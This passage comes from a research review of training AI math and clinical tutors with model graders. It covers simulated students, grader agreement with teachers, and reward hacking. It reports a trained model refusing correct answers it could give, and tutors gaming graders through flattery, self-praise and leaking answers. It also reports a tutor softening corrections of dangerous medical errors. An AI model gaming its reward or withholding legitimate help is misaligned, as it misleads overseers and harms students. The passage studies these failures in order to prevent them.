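The simulators also failed to match real pupils' style. Real pupils averaged about four words a message. GPT-4.1 wrote about eleven when it had an example conversation to follow, and the trained Llama wrote about two. Each simulator sounded much the same from one pupil to the next, whereas some real pupils were chatty and others constantly sounded helpless.

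Teachers had noticed similar problems with an older model. For *Can LLMs Effectively Simulate Human Learners?*, Martynova, Macina and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 teachers who had each tutored MathDial's GPT-3.5 students in about 35 conversations on average. Ten found the simulated students attentive, while attention in real classes is more mixed. Eight saw little emotion, although nearly all thought the text format might be partly responsible. Eight said some of their own pupils give up or go quiet when stuck, which the simulated students did not do. The teachers also described overly technical language, sudden jumps in understanding, and students who dropped their own solution too readily when told it was wrong.

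The teachers interviewed did recognise the student who keeps returning to the same wrong solution, and teachers creating MathDial had rated 79 per cent of the conversations as typical of a sixth-grader. Newer simulations still draw some of the same complaints. In *Developing Authentic Simulated Learners for Mathematics Teacher Learning* (2026), trainee teachers who practised with a simulated fifth-grader in autumn 2025 reported that it was sometimes "talking too much" or "being too smart".

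The two larger studies differ on how often simulated students ask questions. The teachers in Martynova's study noticed a lack of questions, while Scarlatos and colleagues found that prompted models asked for information more often than real pupils did. The studies used different models and instructions, and one of Martynova's teachers had in mind questions that connect the problem to other ideas, which a request for help does not do.

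A simulated student's talkativeness can also distort the reward. MathDial's simulated students wrote 68 per cent of the words in their conversations, while students in the human conversations that Martynova and colleagues examined wrote 12 to 34 per cent. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' rule against tutors who talk more than the student is easy to satisfy when the simulated student is talkative, but a tutor could break it with one ordinary sentence to a child who types four words at a time.

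### Responding to teaching like a pupil

A simulator could reproduce a pupil's spelling, vocabulary and mood and still be poor for training a tutor. If it improved equally after every hint, the tutor could not learn from it which hints are good.

Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested for this by starting each simulated student with a wrong answer that came from a known misconception. The student then received one of three kinds of feedback. Targeted feedback addressed the misconception, misaligned feedback addressed a different one from the same area of mathematics, and generic feedback said only that the answer was wrong. Their selective flip score is

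score = *F*ₜ − ½(*F*ₘ + *F*₉)

where *F*ₜ, *F*ₘ and *F*₉ are the shares of students who switched to the correct answer after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback. A score of 1 means that only the right help works, and a score of 0 means that the right help works no better than the other two kinds on average.

Llama-3.1-8B, the model that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used as their student, corrected arithmetic mistakes 73 per cent of the time after targeted feedback, 68 per cent after misaligned feedback and 59 per cent after generic feedback. Its score was 0.09. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 94, 93 and 92 per cent. With students like these, a tutor that diagnoses the wrong misconception does almost as well as one that diagnoses the right one. This may be another reason Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' tutor did not get better at locating mistakes.

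Adak and colleagues call this kind of hazard "fake confusion", where the student expresses a misunderstanding without an actual gap in knowledge. Do and colleagues' test was somewhat harsh, because it gave the models the wrong answer but not the misconception that had produced it. A simulator that explicitly records what the student has mastered, like PEARL's, might respond more selectively.

Fine-tuning on examples of selective behaviour also raised the score, by up to 0.56. But GPT-4o-mini wrote those examples to follow a rule that students should correct themselves only after targeted feedback. Some real pupils find their mistake when a teacher simply tells them to look again, so a high score shows that a simulator follows the rule, but the rule may not describe children.

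*StudentSim* separately measures a simulator's fidelity, which is how well it reproduces a particular person's own answers, and its responsiveness, which is how often it reaches the correct answer after guidance. In chess, its simulators scored 0.51 for fidelity and 0.91 for responsiveness. GPT-5.4 playing the student scored 0.23 and 0.72. Maia2, which predicts human players' moves but cannot read advice, scored 0.45 and 0.27.

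The fidelity scores are based on comparison with real players' moves, but the responsiveness scores count the recommended move as a success whether or not the real player would have taken the advice. A simulator that followed all advice would therefore get a perfect responsiveness score, although Do and colleagues would regard indiscriminate obedience as a fault.

### Circularity between student and grader

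The remaining hazard in the survey is circularity, which arises when the same or closely related models play the student, supply the reward or judge the result. Suppose a tutor asks the pupil with the bracket, "What does the distributive property imply here?" A simulated student from the same family of models recognises the phrase and expands the bracket correctly. The grader sees a short, open question followed by a correct step and scores the guidance highly. A twelve-year-old might have no idea what the question means, but the reward would not reflect this, and training would make such questions more common.

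PEARL is exposed to this problem because its student, tutor and reward model all come from the Qwen family, and Gemini models both labelled the reward model's training data and rated the simulator's realism. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used a tutor and training grader from the same family, but took their student from a different one. Adak and colleagues recommend evaluating across different models and adding independent checks by people or with real students.

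Having teachers judge the dialogues removes only part of the circularity. In PEARL's blind comparisons, teachers read conversations in which a simulated student gave all the replies. They could object to a question they thought no child would understand, but the transcript would show the student understanding it.

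## How well graders agree with teachers

To test whether a grader model can stand in for teachers, researchers have had both assess the same tutoring, whether single replies, short extracts or whole dialogues, and compared their judgements. The results range from negative correlations to agreement on 94 per cent of pairs. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the studies compared and how they measured agreement.

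### What the measures count

Pairwise agreement is the simplest measure. A teacher and a grader each pick the better of two replies or dialogues, and the researcher counts how often they pick the same one. If ties aren't allowed, random guessing gives 50 per cent agreement.

Researchers use correlation when the grader and the teacher both give numerical scores. Pearson's *r* measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's ρ measures how closely the two rankings of the replies match. Both run from −1 to 1, and unrelated scores give about 0. A grader that gives every reply two points more than the teacher still has a correlation of 1. Correlation also depends on the sample, since a mixture of excellent and terrible replies produces a higher value than a set of similar ones.

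Labels such as "yes", "to some extent" and "no" raise another problem, because one label often dominates. Suppose teachers judge that 78 replies out of 100 identify the student's mistake. A grader that always answers "yes" agrees with them 78 per cent of the time without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each kept their own mix of labels but assigned them at random. For the grader that labels every reply "yes", chance agreement is also 78 per cent, so kappa is 0. A grader that labels 78 replies "yes" and matches the teachers on 90 of the 100 has a chance agreement of 66 per cent and a kappa of 0.71. Fleiss' kappa extends this to more than two raters.

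Macro-F1 treats the teachers' labels as correct and gives rare labels as much weight as common ones. For each label, precision is the share of the grader's uses of it that were right, and recall is the share of the true cases that the grader found. The two combine as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

and macro-F1 is the average over the labels. With three labels, the grader that always says "yes" gets 0.88 for "yes" and 0 for the other two, an average of 0.29. Guessing each label as often as it really occurs gives about 0.33.

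Disagreement among teachers limits how high all these figures can be. Suppose that, for each pair of dialogues, any single teacher has an 80 per cent chance of preferring the one most teachers prefer. Two teachers choosing independently would then agree on 68 per cent of pairs (0.8² + 0.2²). A grader that always chose the dialogue most teachers prefer would agree with a single teacher on only 80 per cent of pairs, which is still more often than two teachers would agree with each other.

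For numerical scores, a grader's correlation with teachers' ratings can be no higher than roughly the square root of the ratings' reliability. Reliability runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when different teachers give similar ratings. If it is 0.81, even a perfect grader would correlate with the ratings at about 0.9.

### Choosing between whole dialogues

Chang and colleagues tested PEARL's reward model on 300 pairs of tutoring dialogues, each pair covering the same problem with the same simulated student. Two experienced teachers read each pair with the reference solution and the student's profile, independently chose between the dialogues, and settled disagreements by discussion. Gemini-3.1-Pro also scored the dialogues, and the researchers grouped the pairs by the margin between its scores. The reported percentages imply 75 low-margin pairs, 102 medium-margin pairs and 123 high-margin pairs.

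| Agreement with teachers (%) | All pairs | High margin | Medium margin | Low margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEARL's reward model | 82.0 | 94.3 | 76.5 | 69.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 78.3 | 90.2 | 71.6 | 68.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 77.0 | 89.4 | 71.6 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 73.0 | 89.4 | 65.7 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.7 | 59.3 | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| MathTutorBench reward model | 50.7 | 50.4 | 54.9 | 45.3 |
| InnoSpark reward model | 46.0 | 50.4 | 45.1 | 40.0 |

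The best evidence that training the reward model worked is the comparison with Qwen3-32B, the model Chang and colleagues built it from. Before training, Qwen3-32B agreed with teachers 54.7 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. Training on Gemini-3-Pro's scores and explanations raised agreement by 27 percentage points, so those scores must have reflected a good deal that teachers also value.

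The lead over GPT-5.1 is much less certain, because it amounts to 11 pairs out of 300 and sampling error alone could move either figure by more than four points. A developer could reasonably conclude that the trained 32-billion-parameter model did about as well as a large commercial one and costs less to run.

The teachers gave an overall preference instead of scoring PEARL's eight dimensions. The comparison is therefore a useful test of the rubric and the grading together, since a fault in either would lower agreement, but it does not show whether the rubric or the grading was at fault in the 54 disagreements. Chang and colleagues also do not report how often the two teachers agreed before discussion, so it is hard to know how far 82 per cent is from the highest achievable figure.

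The margins reflect how differently a Gemini model rated the dialogues in each pair, which may not match how hard teachers found the choice. All the stronger graders did better on pairs with large margins. The overall figure therefore depends on the share of such pairs in the sample, which was 41 per cent here.

On the 75 low-margin pairs, the best grader disagreed with the teachers nearly a third of the time. This result is probably the most relevant to training, because in reinforcement learning the reward model compares eight dialogues from one tutor model about one problem, and these are likely to resemble each other more than dialogues from different tutors do.

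### Why the MathTutorBench reward model did so badly

The reward model that scored 50.7 per cent in this test had done well in its developers' own test. *MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of mathematics tutoring skills and trained the model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, to score open-ended replies. The developers tested it on 482 pairs of replies from Bridge, a collection of real online tutoring chats. Each pair contained a novice tutor's reply and an expert teacher's revision of it. The model scored the revision higher in 84 per cent of the pairs.

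Other graders did worse on the same pairs. Language models given written instructions, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, scored below 70 per cent even when the instructions listed the teaching criteria. Reward models trained on general chat preferences did only slightly better than guessing. Macina and colleagues also excluded topics in the training data from the test, so the model had not simply memorised the material.

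The two kinds of test differ in how similar the choices are. In Maurya and colleagues' labels for MRBench, which draws partly on Bridge, only 12 per cent of novice replies gave adequate guidance and fewer than 2 per cent made the next step clear. For expert replies, the figures were 67 and 76 per cent. A grader can get many of the Bridge pairs right by telling a specific suggestion from a vague "good try". The dialogues in PEARL's test probably had fewer such obvious contrasts.

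Close choices cannot be the whole explanation, because the MathTutorBench model scored only 50.4 per cent even on the high-margin pairs, where GPT-5.1 reached 90 per cent. A more likely cause is that the model was trained to judge single replies rather than whole dialogues. Macina and colleagues trained it to score the tutor's next reply, given a short conversation, and no conversation in their benchmark has more than ten turns. Chang and colleagues used it to choose between complete dialogues, in which a tutor may write seven messages or more. The InnoSpark reward model, from the project that produced EduAlign, also comes from work on single replies, and it did no better than chance either.

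Chang and colleagues also had an interest in the result because they were comparing their own reward model with rivals. That does not imply the test was unfair, but it suited a model trained on whole dialogues scored with PEARL's rubric. Testing PEARL's reward model on the 482 Bridge pairs would show whether its advantage carries over to single replies. For now, the 84 per cent is evidence about how well a model distinguishes expert replies from novice ones, and the 50.7 per cent is evidence against using that same model to reward whole dialogues.

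### Which tutor the teachers preferred

Chang and colleagues also had teachers compare the trained PEARL tutor with five others. The teachers saw the dialogues in random order and did not know which tutor had produced each one. In the results below, a tie counts as half a preference. The last two columns give PEARL's lead, in points out of 100, according to its own reward model and to Gemini-3.1-Pro.

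| PEARL compared with | Teachers preferring PEARL | Lead, own reward model | Lead, Gemini-3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| InnoSpark-plus-72B | 83.3% | +41.0 | +37.1 |
| MuduoLLM-14B | 79.5% | +33.7 | +31.5 |
| Its base model, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66.5% | +13.3 | +15.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.9% | +1.1 | −1.5 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 41.2% | −1.0 | −6.2 |

Both graders ranked the five comparisons in the same order as the teachers did. The preference for PEARL over its base model is good evidence that training improved the tutor's side of the dialogues in ways teachers recognise, at least with a simulated student.

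The graders were less reliable when the tutors were close in quality. The teachers chose GPT-5.1 over PEARL in 52 per cent of comparisons and PEARL in 38 per cent, with the rest tied. PEARL's own reward model scored PEARL slightly higher. Gemini-3.1-Pro scored GPT-5.1 higher, but by only 1.5 points (85.7 to 84.2). It gave Gemini-3-Flash a lead over PEARL four times as large, although the teachers favoured the two commercial tutors about equally.

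The averages may have been so close partly because Gemini-3.1-Pro scored GPT-5.1 much lower than PEARL on controlling answer leakage (51.6 against 76.5). On the other seven dimensions, GPT-5.1 averaged 90.6 and PEARL 85.3. The overall average weights all eight dimensions equally. The teachers' choice of GPT-5.1 would make sense if they gave less weight to leakage, or more to accuracy and adapting to the student, where GPT-5.1 was well ahead.

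Alternatively, the leakage score may have been wrong. PEARL's reward model scored GPT-5.1 at 84.9 for leakage control, 33 points higher than Gemini-3.1-Pro scored it. The two graders had closely related training, yet they differed widely on one of the most important criteria in tutoring. Teachers could have shown which score was right by judging leakage separately, but they recorded only wins, ties and losses.

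### Scores and labels for single replies

The most favourable evidence for numerical scores comes from graders with detailed criteria. *MMTutorBench* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) collects 770 moments from mathematics teaching videos at which a student might get stuck. A tutor model receives images of the handwritten work and has to explain what to notice, name the next operation and carry it out without solving the rest. Each problem has its own rubric of six yes/no criteria. Gemini-2.5-Pro drafted the problem-specific criteria, and people checked every rubric and corrected about 13 per cent.

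With these rubrics, the grader's scores correlated with those of human experts at *r* = 0.725. A grader without the problem-specific criteria reached 0.625. Older measures, which count the words a reply shares with a reference answer or numerically compare the meanings of the two, had correlations between 0.22 and 0.39.

The rubrics mattered more on difficult problems. In a follow-up with 100 new examples, two-thirds of them hard, the grader with rubrics correlated with experts at 0.89 and the one without at 0.45. On the 49 hardest examples, the figures were 0.80 and 0.16. One plausible reason is that a specific rubric describes a correct next step, so the grader does not have to work out the mathematics.

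Yang and colleagues also compared two graders, one from OpenAI and one from the Qwen family. The graders' average scores for the twelve tutor models correlated above 0.98. This is much higher than the grader's correlation with the experts, partly because averaging hundreds of replies removes most of the random error. Changing the grader would therefore hardly alter the ranking of the models, but both graders could still make the same mistakes.

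The experts' agreement with the grader is better evidence for the grading than for the rubric. One criterion in MMTutorBench gives the tutor credit for performing the next operation correctly, and the tutor's instructions include "determine the result". For the pupil with 2(x + 3) = 14, the tutor could do this by expanding the bracket for the pupil. A grader and an expert could agree that this reply meets the criterion, while another teacher might object that the pupil should have done the step.

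*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o as a grader with broader criteria. The researchers recruited eight mathematics tutors, four undergraduates and four PhD students, with an average of about three years' experience. Each of 40 replies to a student's mistake was rated by six of the tutors, from 0 to 10, for usefulness, caring and sounding human. The tutors did not know who or what had written the replies. GPT-4o rated each reply ten times, and the researchers averaged its scores.

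| | Spearman's ρ | Pearson's *r* | Reliability of the tutors' ratings (two sets of 20 replies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.707 | 0.775 | 0.81 and 0.77 |
| Usefulness | 0.541 | 0.618 | 0.82 and 0.82 |
| Caring | 0.787 | 0.866 | 0.81 and 0.78 |
| Sounding human | 0.533 | 0.598 | 0.64 and 0.58 |

The overall correlation of 0.707 is strong for 40 replies, but much of it comes from agreement on caring. Since the tutors' ratings had reliabilities of about 0.8, the highest Pearson correlation to expect is about 0.9, and GPT-4o came close to that for caring. For usefulness it reached only 0.62. The tutors' ratings of usefulness were just as reliable, so disagreement among them cannot explain the lower figure. Cho and colleagues defined a useful reply as one that helps students find and correct their own mistake instead of giving them the answer, which is the quality that matters most when training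 a tutor.

Warmth is easier to recognise from the wording. In another part of the study, novices wrote replies after reading guidance that a model had extracted from expert conversations. About 60 per cent of their replies opened with a phrase like "Great job" or "Good try". The extracted guidance brought novices significantly closer to experts' scores for caring than guidance that experts had put into words themselves, but not for usefulness. A tutor trained on the average of the three scores could likewise improve on caring but not on usefulness.

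Older and smaller graders did far worse. Maurya and colleagues had Prometheus 2 and Llama-3.1-8B label the replies in MRBench on the same eight dimensions as the human annotators. Most of the correlations with the human labels were negative. Prometheus 2's correlations ranged from −0.21 to 0.08 for GPT-4's replies and went as low as −0.67 for replies from Phi3, a small Microsoft model.

Maurya and colleagues concluded that the graders did not understand the teaching concepts well enough. That fits the many correlations near zero, but a strongly negative correlation is odd, because a grader that understood nothing should produce random labels. The researchers instructed the graders to write 1 for "yes" and 3 for "no". If they numbered the human labels in the opposite order, some of the negative signs would come from the coding. Correlation is also a poor measure when nearly every reply has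 the same label, and annotators found that GPT-4 had identified the mistake in 94 per cent of its replies. The experiment used one set of instructions and two fairly weak models, and Maurya and colleagues called it preliminary.

The BEA 2025 Shared Task, in which many teams worked on the same data, gave graders a fuller test. It used four of the MRBench dimensions: identifying the mistake, locating it, providing guidance and making the next step clear. Teams predicted whether people had labelled each reply "yes", "to some extent" or "no". *GRADE* (Bhalerao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly 78 per cent of the labels for identifying the mistake belonged to a single class, so macro-F1 is a better guide here than plain accuracy.

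Bhalerao and colleagues trained and tested open models on the same material and compared the results with earlier teams' results. The best macro-F1 scores on the development data were 0.77 for identifying the mistake, 0.68 for locating it, 0.67 for guidance and 0.69 for a clear next step. These scores are well above the chance level of about 0.33, but the models still made many errors, particularly on the two dimensions closest to scaffolding. Without further training, the open models did much worse, scoring as low as 0.29 for locating the mistake, which is no better than guessing.

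In the same experiments, Bhalerao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B to grade replies, and it scored 0.72 for identifying mistakes. When they used the model's reasoning mode for both training and testing, the score fell to 0.22 because the model solved the students' mathematics problems instead of producing labels. A developer would notice this quickly because the output was in the wrong form, but a grader that produced correctly formatted labels for bad reasons would be harder to catch.

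### When educators disagree with each other

Human judgements of tutoring can be too inconsistent to serve as a precise standard. *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared human tutors from MathDial with MWPTutor, a GPT-4 tutor with added controls to prevent mathematical errors. Both had taught the same simulated student the same 210 problems. The researchers recruited 35 people who reported teaching experience, which the recruitment platform does not verify. Five of them compared the first five turns of each pair of conversations for engagement, empathy, scaffolding and conciseness.

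The annotators agreed only a little more than chance would predict, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.25 for empathy, 0.22 for engagement, 0.17 for scaffolding and 0.11 for conciseness. On average they slightly preferred the GPT-4 tutor, which received about 56 per cent of the votes for scaffolding and for empathy, and 52 or 53 per cent for engagement, counting a tie as half a vote.

Three language models, GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-405B, judged the same pairs. They also preferred the GPT-4 tutor, but by an overwhelming margin on all four qualities, and their scores for individual pairs correlated only weakly with the educators' scores. The models and the educators agreed on which tutor was better overall but mostly disagreed about individual dialogues, and the reward in training depends on those individual judgements.

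The annotators' inconsistency probably explains only some of the weak correlation, because adding up five people's votes cancels part of the noise. With a kappa of 0.17, a grader that tracked the underlying preference perfectly should still have a correlation of roughly 0.7 with the five-person total. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues suspect that the models were also biased towards model-written text.

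The educators had biases too. They rated the GPT-4 tutor as more concise overall, although its conversations had more messages in 135 of the 210 cases. GPT-4's lead on scaffolding was larger in the pairs where the human tutors had labelled more of their own messages as attempts at scaffolding. One annotator's answers about different qualities agreed more closely than different annotators' answers about the same quality, which suggests that annotators formed a general impression and let it influence each answer. A grader trained to reproduce such ratings would learn that general impression along with the criteria.

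Narrower questions produce better agreement. Maurya and colleagues' four annotators had an average kappa of 0.71 on questions such as whether the tutor had revealed the answer. They had also been trained on shared guidelines, so the gap between 0.71 and 0.17 reflects training as well as the questions. Consistent labels are easier for a grader to learn, but narrow labels may leave out what made a teacher prefer one lesson to another.

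In a study of lesson planning, *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), 20 secondary teachers used a rubric to assess learning activities from three AI systems. The systems averaged 10.05, 9.55 and 9.05 out of 11, and the main statistical test found no significant difference between the totals. In their written comments, however, the teachers strongly favoured the highest-scoring system and called its activities more creative and more ready for the classroom.

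The scores were so near the top of the scale that even a clearly better activity could score only slightly higher. Most of the activities met the rubric's standards, such as alignment with objectives and opportunities for interaction. Wang and colleagues' teachers applied the rubric themselves, so even a grader that matched their scores perfectly would have missed much of what they valued. The rubric would also work poorly as a reward, because a tutor model learns little from scores that hardly vary.

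### Why agreement does not make a grader safe to train against

An agreement rate does not distinguish random mistakes from consistent bias, although only random mistakes tend to cancel out in training. Suppose a grader agrees with teachers on 82 per cent of ordinary pairs but always picks a dialogue in which the tutor says "You worked that out all by yourself", whether or not it is true. If the phrase is unrelated to the quality of the teaching, the grader will be right about half the time when only one dialogue contains it. If one pair in a hundred is like this, the bias adds only about one wrong answer in a test of 300 pairs, which nobody would notice.

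Training then makes the phrase more common because it earns a higher reward. Once half of all dialogues contain it, about half of all pairs have it in only one of their two dialogues. The grader's agreement with teachers falls to about 66 per cent, although the grader has not changed. The original test was accurate for the dialogues it used, but the tutor model no longer produces dialogues like those.

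Macina and colleagues warn that models could exploit unknown patterns in the data to get higher scores from their reward model. To look for such patterns, researchers can check whether the dialogues a grader wrongly prefers share features, such as greater length or more praise. They also need teachers who haven't seen the grader's scores to judge new dialogues as the tutor model changes. Chang and colleagues ran a single blind comparison after training, which covered the finished tutor but cannot show when the grader and the teachers began to disagree.

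## What happens when training exploits a grader's errors

Once a tutor model trains against a grader, the grader's errors start to influence what the tutor writes. As an equation, the breakdown of a grader's score in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* is:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Suppose the tutor could either ask the pupil who turned 2(x + 3) = 14 into 2x + 3 = 14 which terms the 2 multiplies, or ask a vaguer question and tell the pupil that they have a real gift for algebra. The numbers below are invented.

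| Reply | True quality | Bias | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear question | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Vaguer question with flattery | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.75 |

If the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.1, the biased grader prefers the flattering reply in about 64 per cent of single comparisons. An unbiased grader with the same noise would choose the clear question 76 per cent of the time. Averaging 100 gradings of each reply reduces the noise to about 0.01. The unbiased grader would then almost always choose the clear question, while the biased one would almost always choose the flattering reply. Training has a similar averaging effect because it combines many small updates.

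Bias also matters more when the tutor's dialogues are similar in quality. Suppose quality, bias and noise vary independently and follow bell curves. On average, each then contributes to a high-scoring dialogue's lead over the average in proportion to its variance, which is the square of its standard deviation. If quality has a standard deviation of 0.2 and bias has one of 0.05, quality contributes 16 times as much as bias. If training reduces the standard deviation of quality to 0.05, the two contribute equally. A grader that was good enough early in training may therefore not be good enough later, even if its bias has stayed the same.

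### Scoring the same replies twice

Nobody can observe true quality directly, so researchers use a stronger grader as a reference. They score the same replies with both graders at intervals during training. A constant difference in strictness would make the reference scores lower throughout, so it cannot explain why the reference score falls while the training grader's score keeps rising. The reference may still have errors that grow as the model's style changes.

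The main studies of this kind trained models to write single replies to medical, scientific or general instruction-following prompts, not to tutor. Their results show how training can exploit a grader, but the effect could be much larger or smaller in tutoring dialogues.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either a weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as the reference. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training grader had newly begun to credit and calculated the share that all three panel models rejected.

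| | GPT-4o-mini, medical | GPT-4o-mini, science | GPT-OSS-120B, medical | GPT-OSS-120B, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with panel before training | 82.9% | 75.8% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| Macro-F1 against human experts | 76.3 | 74.5 | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| New credits rejected by the panel | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% | 15–21%, no trend | 19–28%, no trend |

With GPT-4o-mini, the training score rose sharply, while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. By the end, most of the new credit was for criteria the panel thought the replies had not met. The figures of 65 and 75 per cent are shares of the credit gained since the previous check, not of the whole score. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern on the medical prompts.

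The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 in macro-F1 against human experts' pass/fail labels, with about 3,200 labels in each field, so the panel is a reasonable but far from perfect reference. The experts labelled replies from older GPT-4 models using other rubrics, so these scores don't measure how well the panel judges replies from a model trained to score well with a grader.

GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B had very different effects as graders in training, even though GPT-4o-mini was only four to six points behind in agreement with the experts. Based on agreement alone, a developer might reasonably choose GPT-4o-mini because it is cheaper. The difference in training also appeared on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, where the model trained against GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the model trained against GPT-OSS-120B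 kept its gains.

Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 53,447 false credits into three broad kinds. In 36 per cent, the reply met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 35 per cent, the grader credited something the reply left unsaid. In the remaining 29 per cent, the grader accepted something that was related to the criterion but did not satisfy it. All three could easily occur in tutoring. For instance, a grader might credit a tutor with diagnosing the bracket error because the reply discusses brackets in general.

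In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a sharper decline when they tested models on prompts from outside the training collections. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference. On medical prompts, the reference score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72 per cent. On science prompts, the reference score dropped from 67.5 to about 46 per cent by step 600. Late in training, many replies consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

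These experiments still rely on another model to judge quality. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* partly avoids this problem with CHERRL, a test environment that adds a known bias to the reward. One grader scores each reply normally, and another adds 0.5 whenever it detects a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The researchers can then see exactly how much of the score comes from the bias.

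In six of eight experiments, the model learned to produce the rewarded feature, and its total score rose while its normal score stalled or fell. In the other two, it did not learn the feature during the run, possibly because the feature was too rare in its early replies. When the bonus rewarded self-praise, the model's HealthBench score fell from 42.8 before training to 36.1, while a model trained without a bonus scored 47.4.

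Models learned to exploit a grader's bias sooner when the favoured feature already tended to appear in good replies. Exploitation became visible as early as step 68 and as late as step 478. This could be a problem for tutoring, where encouragement often accompanies good teaching. If a grader overvalues encouragement, early training may reinforce it along with the teaching, and later training may increase it well beyond what helps the student.

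### What went wrong in a clinical tutor

In the clearest tutoring examples, the tutor learned to give away the answer early. The tutor in *ClinTutor-R1* did this with the diagnosis when its reward depended on the group of simulated medical students reaching it. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues saw the same behaviour in mathematics when they rewarded only the student's success.

Rewarding friendliness caused a more dangerous problem. When a student proposed a dangerous medical inference, the tutor sometimes softened its correction or avoided making one. Agreeing is an easy way to sound friendly, although a tutor can also correct a student safely in a friendly tone. The paper describes both behaviours but doesn't report how often they occurred.

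In both cases the reward measured the wrong thing, so these are closer to faults in the rubric than to grading errors. The evidence that tutor training exploits grading errors is weaker. Macina and colleagues found high leakage when they retested Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' tutor. This may mean that the training grader missed many replies that gave away the answer, but the two projects' figures are not directly comparable.

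### Hard constraints

The final version of ClinTutor-R1 scores the structure of the tutor's output, its analysis of the students, and clinical accuracy and safety. If a reply gets a negative score for factual correctness, safety or required structure, the whole reward becomes −15, so a pleasant tone cannot make up for leaving a dangerous mistake uncorrected.

The researchers tested this penalty by training a version of the tutor without it. GPT-4.1 rated both tutors from 1 to 10 in simulated teaching sessions. Without the penalty, the rating for medical professionalism and safety fell from 8.26 to 6.92 on one set of cases and from 8.53 to 7.15 on another. The ratings for teaching strategy changed by at most 0.03, so by GPT-4.1's ratings, the penalty made the tutor safer and barely affected its teaching.

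During training, the share of replies that triggered the penalty fell from 8–12 per cent to below 2 per cent. The tutor may have learned to be safer, or it may have learned which unsafe replies the grader misses. Outside checks make the second explanation less likely. Three medical education experts rated the final tutor's safety at 8.57 across 100 dialogues, compared with 8.52 for OpenAI's o3. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 also gave the tutor high overall ratings. The experts did not rate the version without the penalty, so the evidence for the penalty's effect comes only from GPT-4.1.

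In a separate test, the researchers gave one simulated student in each group a misconception. After the tutor's guidance, the student acknowledged and corrected errors involving safety or ethics 88.6 per cent of the time. This suggests the final tutor does challenge dangerous ideas, although simulated students tend to accept correction more readily than people.

A large penalty can also hide differences between acceptable replies. Suppose three acceptable replies earn 6, 7 and 8, and an unsafe one earns −15. After GRPO's normalisation, their advantages are about 0.47, 0.58, 0.68 and −1.73, so training strongly discourages the unsafe reply but encourages the other three almost equally. Without the unsafe reply, the other three would have advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. This loss of contrast matters less as violations become rare. A constraint also works only if the grader detects the violation,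 so it suits clear failures, such as a false medical statement, better than judgements about whether a hint gives away too much.

### Using several graders

A developer can require several graders to accept a reply before it earns full reward. Suppose each of two graders wrongly accepts a heavy hint 20 per cent of the time. Both will accept it only 4 per cent of the time if their mistakes are independent, but still 20 per cent of the time if they always make the same mistakes. Asking one model several times, as Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues did, reduces noise but not that model's bias.

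Different models may have similar weaknesses as graders. Mahmoud and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but both models' false credits were divided among the three kinds of error in nearly the same proportions. This is a reason to doubt that their errors are independent, though it does not show that the two graders erred on the same replies.

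Requiring two graders to agree also rejects more good replies. If each grader independently rejects 10 per cent of them, the pair will reject 19 per cent. Training can also exaggerate this kind of error. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes a trained model that refuses to give correct answers it could give, because its grader rejected answers of that kind. A tutor whose graders misclassify explanations as giving away the answer could learn to withhold explanations that a stuck student needs.

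Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested other ways of combining graders in medical and scientific training. They trained the same starting model with the same rubric under each of five graders, and the resulting models scored from 0.296 to 0.339 on HealthBench. A model trained on the average of two graders' scores reached 0.307, between the 0.296 and 0.338 reached by models trained with each of those graders alone. If only one of two graders has a bias, averaging their scores halves the bias but does not remove it.

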